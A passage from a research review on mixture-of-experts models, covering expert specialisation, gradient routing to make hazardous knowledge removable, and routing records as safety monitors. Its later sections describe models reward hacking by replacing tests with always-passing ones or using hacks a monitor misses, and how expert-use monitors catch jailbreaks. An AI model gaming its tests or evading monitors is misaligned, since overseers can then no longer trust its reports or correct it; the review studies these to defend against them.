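The mathematics of the penalty supports this. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick write each token's vector as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is what the tokens in the batch have in common and the $\xi_i$ average to zero. When the scores are small, softmax is nearly linear, so the average shares depend only on $P\mu$. The shares are equal only if $P\mu$ adds the same amount to every expert's score, which has no effect on which experts are chosen. The router therefore learns to ignore whatever the tokens share. That includes the subject if the batch is all legal documents, but in a varied batch the subject helps distinguish tokens, so the router can use it.

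*Demons in the Detail* (2025) reports an experiment that fits this account. Experts showed hardly any preference for particular domains when the penalty applied to one or two texts at a time. When it applied across the whole training batch, they developed clear preferences for code, mathematics and literature, and the models also performed better. The mixing of subjects therefore results partly from how developers train the router. But it's unclear how much of the mixing in OLMoE this explains. Lasy and colleagues note that OLMoE's batches contain four million tokens, enough to cover many topics, so this explanation holds only if the penalty applied to small parts of a batch.

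### How good the descriptions are

Lasy and colleagues also used their features to write descriptions of experts. They gave a language model examples for each of an expert's 45 most predictive features, including cases where the feature was active but the router chose other experts. The model summarised the examples in a paragraph, which another model used to judge which passages the expert had been active on. In gpt-oss-20b, the descriptions had an average F1 score of 0.49, compared with 0.30 for a list of the expert's most frequent tokens. In OLMoE, the scores were 0.60 and 0.34. Always answering "yes" would have scored 0.26, since the expert had been active on only 15% of the test passages.

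They also tested the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues, which scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. These scores are far below the original 0.8, but the original test was more lenient. It used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67. It also accepted looser matches and drew its positive passages from those where the expert had its greatest effect. An average OLMoE expert processes one token in eight, or about 250,000 of the two million, but each label was written from and tested on the top 40 examples. The labels may describe those examples well but reveal little about the other tokens the expert processes. In the stricter test, 19% of the labels for OLMoE were so narrow that they scored zero.

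### Experts that run on everything

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that most of the routing weight goes to the same experts regardless of subject. They divided exam questions from the MMLU benchmark into nine domains and looked for experts that ranked highly in nearly all of them. In each layer of three models, they found a "standing committee" of one to five such experts. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight.

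By default, the study recorded routing only at the last token of each question. All the questions were multiple choice, so that token appears in a similar format whatever the subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routing can be misleading at this stage, before the model starts to answer. In its late layers, gpt-oss-20b used the same experts while reading an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The routing diverged once the model began to answer the question.

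Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees, but with mostly different members. In the 14 layers with published results for both datasets, the committees for exam questions had 32 members in total, and only 8 were also in the committees for web text. A few experts may dominate on any given kind of text, but which experts those are depends on the kind of text.

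Committee members do seem to matter. Wang, Xu and colleagues give three example layers in DeepSeek-V2-Lite where blocking the committee members in that layer alone cut the share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%. They acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with blocking other experts that run equally often, so the drop could reflect how much of the layer they removed.

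### Languages that route apart

Experts separate most clearly by language. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the 30 experts that each language used most in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Languages with plenty of training data, such as English, shared almost none of these experts with languages that have little, such as Bengali and Swahili. But 30 experts are only 0.5% of the model's total, and English and Chinese also shared hardly any with each other.

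Swahili's and Russian's experts both overlapped most with English's in the middle layers. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, Swahili's overlap with English was 0.04 in early layers, 0.19 in middle layers and 0.04 in late layers. Russian's was 0.41, 0.43 and 0.17. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) and *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describe the same pattern. The second paper also found no overlap between the experts specialised in languages and those specialised in mathematics and medicine.

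An ability isn't necessarily confined to the experts that handle its inputs. When Zheng and colleagues trained 128 experts selected for Bengali on Bengali text, the model's F1 score on Bengali questions rose from 51.5% to 54.2%. Training 128 random experts on the same text raised it to 53.5%, and training experts selected for Indonesian on Indonesian text raised it to 54.0%. In another model, Phi-3.5-MoE, the selected experts had a bigger advantage over random ones, 46.9% to 41.9%.

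### Experts with one neuron each

If experts mix concepts because there are too few experts for all the concepts in text, using many tiny experts might reduce the mixing. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained a model with 1,024 single-neuron experts in each of its eight layers. Their router places tokens and experts in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's. Researchers can therefore use an expert's position to look for its role.

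Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected such experts and judged only about 15% to have one clear concept, such as words for time or European capitals, and 65% to be moderately polysemantic. The others transformed one concept into another or absorbed common words and stray symbols. These results cast doubt on their description of the experts as monosemantic by construction, which they base on each expert reading along one direction and writing along one.

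Some of the clear experts had strong effects. Steering the router towards an expert for time words raised the probability of those words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts. Blocking one geographic expert cut the probability of place names and similar words by 23% on suitable prompts. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but a random expert had only about a 1% chance of running on a given token. Steering worked comparably well with ordinary routers, so the geometric design mainly makes experts easier to find. The model has only about 80 million weights, and nobody has shown that the approach works in a large model.

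### Where the findings conflict

Many of these results are compatible because they concern different units. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked single neurons in six models. They scored a neuron's importance for a domain as

$$I = \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \left[p(t)\, a(t)\right]^2}$$

where $a(t)$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$, $p(t)$ is the weight the router gave its expert, and $w$ is the vector through which the neuron writes to the stream. The top 6.25% of neurons for two samples from the same domain overlapped by 58 to 74%. For samples from different domains, the overlap was 15 to 24%, and chance would give about 6%.

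These models have neurons that specialise in domains, but the neurons are spread over experts that also serve other domains. For each domain, 13 to 23% of experts held more than their share of the neurons important to that domain alone, and the router tended to send those experts more of that domain's text. This explains how one researcher can find that medical text goes more often to certain experts and another that those experts have no single subject. The importance score includes the router's weight, which accounts for some of the link to routing. After Zhou and colleagues adjusted for how often each expert ran, the link was weaker but still present in every model.

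Zhou and colleagues' results also help explain the standing committees. Both studies tested Qwen3-30B-A3B. On exam questions, the sets of top experts in different domains overlapped by 87% on average, yet Zhou and colleagues found that experts linked to a domain received a share of its tokens 26 percentage points higher than their share in other domains. They used whole texts instead of a single token, and their domains included Chinese and code. They also found that multiple-choice and free-text samples of the same material shared only 35% of their important neurons, so a benchmark that uses one format throughout will make its subjects look more alike.

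Herbst and Lasy disagree more substantially, because both teams make claims about what a whole expert does. Lasy and colleagues have the better evidence, since their test covers ordinary passages as well as those where an expert responds most strongly. Herbst and colleagues may still be right that neurons within experts are cleaner than those in dense models.

Descriptions of experts can also go out of date during training. Zhou and colleagues found that in many stretches of OLMoE's pre-training, no more than 5% of the routing load moved between experts while the ranking of neurons changed considerably. An expert's load can therefore stay about the same while its contents change. The rankings barely moved after the first round of fine-tuning, so descriptions written then are less likely to go out of date.

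Lasy and colleagues suggest that combinations of experts might be easier to interpret than single experts. But there are 35,960 ways to choose 4 of 32 experts in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, and about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 of 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. An overseer would have to group these combinations before describing them.

Removing a capability by deleting an expert places stricter demands on the expert than describing what it does. Other researchers have deleted half of a model's experts while keeping most of its coding ability, or turned a model's refusals on and off through a small set of experts. Lasy and colleagues point out that these results show that an expert takes part in a behaviour, not that it does nothing else. To remove virology by deleting an expert, a developer would need that expert to hold little besides virology and the rest of the network to hold almost none of it.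 Ordinary training doesn't reward either condition, so the developer would have to train for both.

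## Training a capability into a removable part

Gradient routing makes a capability easier to delete because developers choose where the model will store it before the model learns it. An ordinary MoE model may develop a specialised expert by itself, but someone has to find that expert and work out what else it does.

### Choosing where learning goes

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method as a change to how gradients travel backwards through a network. Normally, the training algorithm works out how a unit $v$ affected the error by adding up its effects through every unit $u$ that takes input from it. Gradient routing multiplies each of those backward links by a number $\alpha$ that depends on the training example $z$:

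$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}(z)\, \frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v}$$

Here $L(z)$ is the error, and the tildes mark the altered gradients. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. If an $\alpha$ is 0, the network learns nothing through that link from that example. The forward computation doesn't change, so the whole network still processes the example.

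In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradients to all but one of the numbers in the residual stream across layers 6 to 18. After training, that number was linked to California, but also to Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had applied this only to "California". Raising the number made the model write about California.

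Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for this spread to related, unlabelled data. In their account, labelled examples first build useful features in the reserved part. When related text arrives without a label, those features are active and already help to predict it, which leaves less error to drive other weights to learn the same thing.

Absorption requires the reserved part to run on unlabelled text. In DEMix, an older design, each subject has its own block, which runs only on text labelled with that subject. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove a small model's ability to predict stories about forests. When some labels were missing, deleting the DEMix forest block improved the model's predictions of forest stories, because the general block had learned from the unlabelled ones and had trained on far more text.

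They also tested virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights, routing 20 tokens such as "virus" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text, so the damage wasn't selective at first. The team then repaired the model with a little training on general text and tried to restore its virology knowledge with two documents. After both steps, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on general text, so the removal was now selective but modest.

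### Mislabelled data and leakage

Developers can't label a web-sized dataset perfectly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that finds 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of the text it flags is hazardous. Filtering with it discards over 8% of the training data. Setting it to flag less text would leave more hazardous text in.

Their version of gradient routing, selective gradient masking, reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and treats text in three ways:

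- Text that is confidently labelled as the target subject runs through the whole network but changes only the reserved weights.
- Text that is confidently labelled as harmless runs with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- All other text runs through everything and can change everything.

After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero. Whatever the other weights have learned about the target subject is leakage. Shilov and colleagues measure it as

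$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{target tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled target tokens in the training data}}$$

Researchers trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to make Spanish removable. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled. After the researchers deleted the removable part, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore about 0.7%, the ratio of the two token counts. Data filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because an ordinary model learns fully from whatever the filter misses.

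In the largest model in this test, which had 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. But even a low rate can let through a lot of information if the dataset is large. At 0.7%, a billion unlabelled virology tokens would teach the rest of the model as much as seven million tokens of ordinary training, though nobody knows what the rate would be at that scale.

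The evidence for absorption as the cause is mixed. Training on unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights, as the theory predicts. But it also produced updates to the other weights almost as large as those from English text, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

They then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A high figure for biology means the removal worked, while a high figure for any other subject means the model got worse at something it was meant to keep. A negative figure means the model did better than an ordinary one.

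| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and the related sciences | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The filtered models did better on general topics because they spent the same training budget on a smaller range of subjects. The masked model resisted relearning biology as well as the more strictly filtered model did. It took 350 steps of fine-tuning on a mix that was half biology to regain an ordinary model's loss on the subject. A model treated with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) took only 50 steps. RMU fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its activations on target text.

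Even before deletion, the complete model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute, probably because biology text could change just one in every 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. Looser masks recovered much of the lost performance while still allowing strong removal. A developer who wants to give trusted users the biology capability would need such a compromise.

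### One model with several levels of access

Developers may want to give a vaccine laboratory a model with virology capabilities, a bank's defenders one with cybersecurity capabilities, and the public one with neither. Filtering the training data requires a separate training run for each combination. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which produce all the combinations in a single run.

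In GRAM, every MLP block consists of a large core and one small module for each restricted subject. The block's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. No router chooses the modules. During training, the label on the data does, and afterwards the operator does. Attention and all other shared weights follow the same rules as the core:

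| Training batch | Parts that run | Parts that change |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core, and with probability $p_{cr}$ one random module | Everything that runs |
| Text on restricted subject $i$ | Core and module $i$ | Module $i$, and with probability $p_{as}$ the core |

The setting $p_{cr}$ trains the core to work with or without modules. When it was 0, the core performed worse whenever a module was on, and when it was 1, the core performed badly without one.

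The setting $p_{as}$ allows leakage by design. Roland and colleagues set it to 0.3 in their main story experiment and 0.5 in their test on dangerous subjects, so in that test the core learned directly from half of the virology batches. They accept the leakage because it improves the core's general knowledge, and the modules that build on the core work better.

They report results as a compute ratio. Let $s(\ell)$ be the number of training steps at which an ordinary model, trained on all the data, reaches loss $\ell$ on a subject. Then

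$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{s(\ell_{\text{tested model}})}{s(\ell_{\text{ordinary model at the end}})}$$

A ratio of 0.77 means the tested model predicts text on the subject as well as the ordinary model did 77% of the way through training. The ratio should be near 1 for subjects a user may access and low for the others.

In the first experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 26 million weights on children's stories and restricted four of the 48 topics, including alien encounters and bygone eras. They compared GRAM with filtering, DEMix, MaxEnt (which fine-tunes a finished model to be uncertain about a subject), and LoRA adapters (small additions trained on top of a frozen model that has seen only general text). The last column shows results on the forgotten topics after fine-tuning on 128 passages from each.

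| Method | General topics | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

A model that has never read a story about aliens can still predict most of the words in one, so a ratio of 0.77 for a forgotten topic doesn't mean the removal failed. Filtering gives about the same ratio, so GRAM removed roughly as much as never training on the topic would have. Setting $p_{as}$ to 0 lowered the ratio to 0.69 for forgotten topics, but also lowered it to 0.88 for retained ones. With $p_{as}$ at 1, the ratios were 0.89 for forgotten topics and 1.04 for retained ones.

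The more realistic test used a model with 800 million weights and 16 billion tokens of web text, papers and code. The restricted subjects, with about 40 million tokens each, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again came close to filtering on general, retained and forgotten subjects, with a fifth of the training compute. Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on half a million tokens from each forgotten subject. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while the fine-tuning undid most of MaxEnt's removal. This was a small attack, and they expect a larger one to recover some of the capability even from a filtered model.

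LoRA adapters did as well as GRAM in this test, which suggests that keeping the restricted knowledge in a separate part matters more than how it is trained. But GRAM's modules worked together when all four were on, while the adapters interfered with one another. GRAM also worked better when half the training data had no labels. In a model with 400 million weights, the forgotten subjects had a compute ratio of 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. GRAM ran and updated every module on unlabelled text, so absorption could occur, whereas the other two methods had to treat that text as general.

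Roland and colleagues also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion weights and looked at the version that keeps virology but loses the other three subjects. With filtering, the ratio for the forgotten subjects fell as models grew, probably because larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge that can't be picked up from general text. GRAM followed the same trend. At 5 billion weights, it did unexpectedly well on virology, but the team had changed how it combined gradients and had kept a setting that oversampled the restricted data. The team did only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

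Like the experts in an MoE model, active GRAM modules can still influence one another through the residual stream. GRAM helps with containment because a module can be switched off, and weights that don't run can't exchange information with the rest of the model.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Gradient routing during pre-training cannot help with a model that has already been trained. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to move dangerous knowledge within trained MoE models. Their method, REX, adds new experts, concentrates the knowledge in them and then removes them.

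The first is expert expansion. Jin and colleagues count how often the router selects each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In every layer, they copy the eight experts with the largest difference between the two rates. They use the copies as the new experts and scale down the originals to weaken the knowledge stored in them.

Selective gradient masking then lets hazardous text change only the new experts and general text change only the original ones. The new experts can't run on general text, so the original experts have to process it alone. Both kinds of text train the routers, while attention and the other shared weights stay frozen.

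The third component, routing differentiation, trains the routers to send hazardous text to the new experts. One penalty applies if these experts get too small a share of the routing weight on hazardous text or too large a share on general text. Another applies on general text if a new expert comes too close to being selected:

$$\max\left(0,\ \delta - (s_K - h_{\max})\right)$$

Here $h_{\max}$ is the highest score of any new expert, $s_K$ is the lowest score that still gets an original expert selected, and $\delta$ is the required gap. After training on biology, the new experts received 65 to 76% of the routing weight on hazardous text, depending on the model.

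Removing these experts left much of the hazardous biological knowledge in the original experts, attention and other shared weights. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of such knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, the original Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 83.2%, and the model still scored 62.9% after the removal. Jin and colleagues therefore applied RMU to the remaining experts in a few early layers, including those that run on every token. This lowered the score to 32.4%.

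The cleaned model scored 80.8% with the new experts put back, so removing them lowered the score by 48.4 points. Removing them also lowered the score on MMLU, the general exam benchmark, by 2.9 points. That left MMLU 5.2 points below the original model's score, because the earlier steps had also lowered it.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the new experts store the hazardous knowledge, but the 48.4-point drop probably overstates how much they store. In another model, Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the score by 15.1 points before the cleanup and by 32.3 points after it, even though the cleanup didn't change those experts. The cleanup trained the remaining experts to scramble activations on hazardous text, and the new experts may let that text bypass them. Some of the knowledge that the model can use only with the new experts in place could therefore be in shared weights.

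REX's clearest advantage appeared after fine-tuning. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores for Qwen3.5 before and after 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data.

| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU, the best usable rival before fine-tuning | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX's cleanup alone, with no new experts | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| REX, fine-tuned without the new experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
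| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts in place, then cut | 32.4% | 42.8% |

In the last row, the developer puts the new experts back, fine-tunes the complete model and removes them again just before release. While the experts are in place, they absorb much of what the model relearns about the subject. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have them, so the 63.0% in the row above is a better guide to what further training could restore. A deliberate attack might restore more, because Jin and colleagues had removed life-science material from the fine-tuning data.

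### Grouping experts without naming subjects

All these methods need someone to label the dangerous subject. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trains an MoE model to form groups of experts without such labels. The method assumes that a document usually stays on one subject. The router averages its expert scores over the whole document to pick a pool of experts, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. Pool size varies randomly between documents so that the model learns to work with groups of different sizes.

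Wang and colleagues apply the load-balancing penalty over many documents at once so that it doesn't scatter each document's tokens across all the experts. They trained a model with 14 billion weights, about 1 billion of which are active for each token, on a trillion tokens. The model scored slightly below a standard MoE model on four of five groups of benchmarks.

Its experts grouped by topics such as health or US politics, while those in the standard model grouped by features such as prepositions. For each subject area, the team kept only the most relevant experts. Keeping 25% of the experts lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by 3 points. In the standard model, accuracy fell by 10 and 15 points.

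To remove biology, a developer needs the model to fail at biology without its biology experts. These tests show that a small group of biology experts is nearly enough for biology, but the other experts might be able to answer the same questions. Attention and one shared expert also run on every document and could hold some of the knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off risky subjects, but they don't report testing this. A simple test would be to delete the biology group, measure performance on biology and everything else, and then see how quickly fine-tuning restores the biology.

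### Bad behaviour that a monitor only partly detects

Gradient routing can also separate behaviours. In reinforcement learning, models often earn reward in ways their developers didn't intend. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers can penalise the attempts that a monitor flags, but the model may then learn the hacks that the monitor misses.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, instead use the monitor to decide which neurons each attempt changes. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of neurons to a frozen model, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. If the monitor flags an attempt, the attempt keeps its reward but changes only the forget adapter. Unflagged attempts change both. The model also practises on a separate set of tasks with only the retain adapter running. After training, the developers delete the forget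 adapter. Because flagged attempts keep their reward, training doesn't directly encourage the model to hide hacks from the monitor.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine numbers to reach a target and return a program that tests its answer. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first. With a penalty for flagged attempts, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the single-use rule in about 26% of its attempts. With GRAFT, it replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts during training, but deleting the forget adapter reduced all cheating to almost zero. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. The routing was necessary, because when both adapters learned from everything, deleting one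 left a cheating rate of about 22%.

This experiment doesn't show that GRAFT removes hacks the monitor can't detect, because the model was already earning the reward in a detectable way and never took up the undetectable ones. Six smaller experiments with a model of 135 million weights provide better evidence. In one, the model earned extra reward for saying that a banana is "actually" or "indeed" yellow, and the monitor missed "indeed". In some of these experiments, the model used undetectable hacks throughout training, and deleting the forget adapter suppressed them too.

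Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When prompted to cheat, the finished model did so in none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and each method had only one training run. Without the prompt, most methods had low hacking rates, and GRAFT had no clear advantage.

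It's uncertain why undetected hacks end up in the forget adapter. Absorption is one possibility, but in exploratory tests Ward and colleagues didn't find the strong separation of gradients between adapters that Shilov and colleagues had reported. Another possibility is that the forget adapter already makes hacks of every kind likely, so an undetected hack teaches the retain adapter little new. That mechanism would fail for a hack that has nothing in common with the ones the monitor flags.

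### Dangerous skills made from harmless ones

Even if a subject is removed perfectly, a model might still develop a dangerous skill by combining harmless ones, as Watts and Sokol concede about their own proposal. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, so a model might work out the rest without having read about weapons.

Developers can make the removable part broader, but removing it then takes away more useful capability. Selective gradient masking aimed at biology already caused large losses in medicine and chemistry. With REX, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75% of the fall in the score. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can separate closely related skills with less loss than filtering causes, but accept that removing one skill may unavoidably harm the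 other.

A user can also supply the removed information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to be vulnerable to this, as filtered models are. An agent that can search the web could find the information without help. Removal works best when the knowledge is hard to obtain or takes long practice to use, and it does little when a few pages of text would supply what is missing.

Modules can also combine, so four GRAM modules give 16 possible versions of a model, and 20 would give about a million, too many for an overseer to test. A user with access to both virology and cybersecurity might be able to do things that neither module allows alone. GRAM's modules work well together, which is one of its advantages but also increases this risk.

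Experiments on knowledge removal mostly measure how well a model predicts text or answers multiple-choice questions. Neither measure shows whether someone could use the reduced model to complete a dangerous task. A better test would give people the reduced model, a textbook and the usual tools, and compare their progress with that of people who have the complete model.

### Capabilities nobody has named

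Most of these methods require developers to know what they want to remove before training starts. They can collect papers on virology, but there is no comparable collection of texts that teach a model to deceive its overseers, and such a tendency might come from ordinary text and rewards. If nobody labels the data that produces it, training can place it anywhere in the network. Absorption helps only when the unlabelled data resembles labelled data.

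REX lets developers choose the subject after pre-training, which is useful if they discover a danger late, but they still need examples of that subject. GRAFT needs a monitor that recognises at least some of the bad behaviour. EMO needs no labels during training, but someone must later decide which group of experts to delete and check that the capability has gone.

The models in these studies are also much smaller than frontier models. GRAM has reached 5 billion weights, and GRAFT has reached 8 billion in reinforcement learning. Roland and colleagues haven't tested whether GRAM's separation survives the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that usually follow pre-training. REX's results give some reason for concern. Under the fine-tuning procedure that suited REX best, the WMDP-Bio score rose by about 10 points in Qwen3.5 and from 29.6% to 55.0% in Intern-S2.

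## Using the record of expert choices as a monitor

A developer who can't remove a dangerous capability, or whose customers need it, can still watch for its use. In an MoE model, the developer can do this with the routing record, without relying on the model's written reasoning. This would work best if certain experts ran whenever the model used the capability and at no other time.

### What the record contains

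Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, limit the size of a routing record by counting the router's possible choices. If the router chooses $k$ of $n$ experts in each of $L$ layers, one token's record holds at most

$$L \log_2 \binom{n}{k} \text{ bits}$$

There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 of 128 experts, so the choice in each layer carries at most about 40 bits. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 such layers, so the limit is about 1,940 bits, or 242 bytes, per token. A simple log that uses one byte per chosen expert would take 384 bytes per token, while the token itself fits in three. Logging a billion tokens this way would take 384 gigabytes.

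The router has to choose experts anyway, so collecting its choices doesn't require running another model. The main overhead is moving and storing the data. A simple classifier that reads the record also needs far less computation than a language model that reads chains of thought.

Privacy is a more serious drawback. Nuriyev and Kulp ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text and trained a decoder to reconstruct the text from the expert choices. On new passages of 32 tokens, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler decoder that used one token's record at a time recovered 63.1%. The test used records from all 24 layers and a decoder trained on the same model, so an outsider with a partial record would probably do worse. But an operator who keeps the full record should protect it as carefully as the conversations.

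### Why a large record may reveal little

In gpt-oss-20b, which chooses 4 of 32 experts in each layer, the record of expert choices can carry at most 363 bits per token. Nuriyev and Kulp lowered this limit to 206 bits by measuring how unevenly the router uses the possible combinations. The true figure is lower still, because the choice in one layer partly predicts the choices in others.

Much of the remaining information in the record is already in the text. Apart from small numerical errors, a given model always produces the same expert choices for the same text. An overseer with the text and the weights could therefore recompute the record, so strictly speaking it adds no information. It is useful only if it makes some fact about the computation easier to find.

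If a router chose experts purely by the spelling of each token, its record could identify every word in a conversation but would give a monitor no information beyond the words themselves. A single bit that reliably indicated whether the model was planning to deceive someone would be far more useful.

### Harmful and harmless prompts in existing models

In *RouteScan*, Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitor can detect harmful requests by measuring how much work each expert does. They counted the threads (small units of parallel work) that the graphics processor launched for each expert while the model processed the prompt, rather than reading the router's log. In a check on OLMoE, the thread counts rose linearly with the number of tokens sent to each expert.

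For expert $e$ in layer $l$, the monitor uses the share

$$p_{l,e} = \frac{n_{l,e}}{\sum_{e'} n_{l,e'}}$$

where $n_{l,e}$ is the expert's thread count. It adds four figures per layer that describe how widely the work was spread. A program then selects the measurements that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts most consistently across datasets, and a linear classifier combines them into a risk score.

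The team tested four open models on two kinds of graphics processor. Each time, they trained the classifier on several collections of harmful prompts and tested it on one left out of training. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The AUROC ranged from 0.919 to 0.9985, where guessing would give 0.5. With a fixed threshold, the classifier was right on 85 to 98% of prompts.

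These results are strong, but the harmless prompts make them hard to interpret. Lv and colleagues made each harmless prompt by replacing the harmful words in a harmful one with safe words. The classifier therefore can't rely on sentence structure, but it can still rely on vocabulary, which expert choices reveal well. Testing on a new collection doesn't fully solve the problem, because collections of harmful prompts tend to cover the same subjects. A better test of whether the monitor detects harmful intent would include harmless questions about explosives, drugs and hacking.

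The classifier also detected jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. After training on one jailbreak method, it achieved an AUROC of at least 0.954 on two others. But the harmless prompts in this test were not disguised, so the classifier could have been responding partly to the disguise.

False alarms would be a problem in ordinary use. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful requests while wrongly flagging 10% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would raise 900 correct alarms and 99,900 false ones. Such a monitor could select requests for a more resource-intensive check, but it couldn't reliably block requests by itself.

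Adding up the work over the whole prompt protects privacy better than recording it token by token. Lv and colleagues tried to reconstruct invented medical prompts from the thread counts and never recovered an exact name, date or other sensitive detail, though the counts weakly indicated whether a prompt concerned cancer. This monitor stops before the model starts to answer, so it can help detect misuse by users but provides no evidence about plans that a model forms while it works.

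A smaller study found much less separation. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, compared how often each of Mixtral-8x7B's 256 experts was chosen on 10 harmless and 10 harmful prompts, as a share of all choices in that expert's layer. The share differed by less than 5 percentage points between the two groups for 216 experts. Of the other 40, 22 had a larger share on harmless prompts and 18 on harmful ones.

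With so few prompts, some of these differences could be due to chance. Siddiky chose the thresholds after inspecting the data and didn't shuffle the prompts between groups to see how many experts would pass by chance. He found no small, fixed set of experts that accounted for harmful behaviour.

He also switched off the five experts most skewed towards harmless prompts and gave the model 100 harmful requests. Refusals fell from 24 to 14. When he instead chose the five experts by how strongly the router's weights for them affected the model's error, refusals fell from 34 to 22. The unaltered model's refusals differed by 10 between the two runs, which is as large as the first effect and nearly as large as the second. The second result is more convincing because 15 answers changed from refusal to compliance and only 3 changed the other way, compared with 18 and 8 in the first run. Without a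 test of five random experts, it's unclear how much the choice mattered.

Lv and colleagues could detect harmful prompts even if no single expert reveals them, because a classifier can add up many small differences in expert use. Suppose each of 1,000 experts runs more on harmful prompts, by a tenth of the normal variation between prompts. Ranking prompts by one expert's use would place a harmful prompt above a harmless one 53% of the time. If the experts varied independently, combining all 1,000 would do so 99% of the time. Real experts' workloads are correlated, so the gain would be smaller. Alarms from this kind of monitor are also hard to explain, since the evidence is spread over hundreds of experts that each do many other things.

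### Labelled parts and a combined alarm

Watts and Sokol want developers to decide in advance what an expert's activity will mean. They have reported no experiments on the design, which has three stages:

- A commander, similar to an ordinary MoE transformer, does the general planning. Some of its experts have labels such as long-term planning, deception or evading detection.
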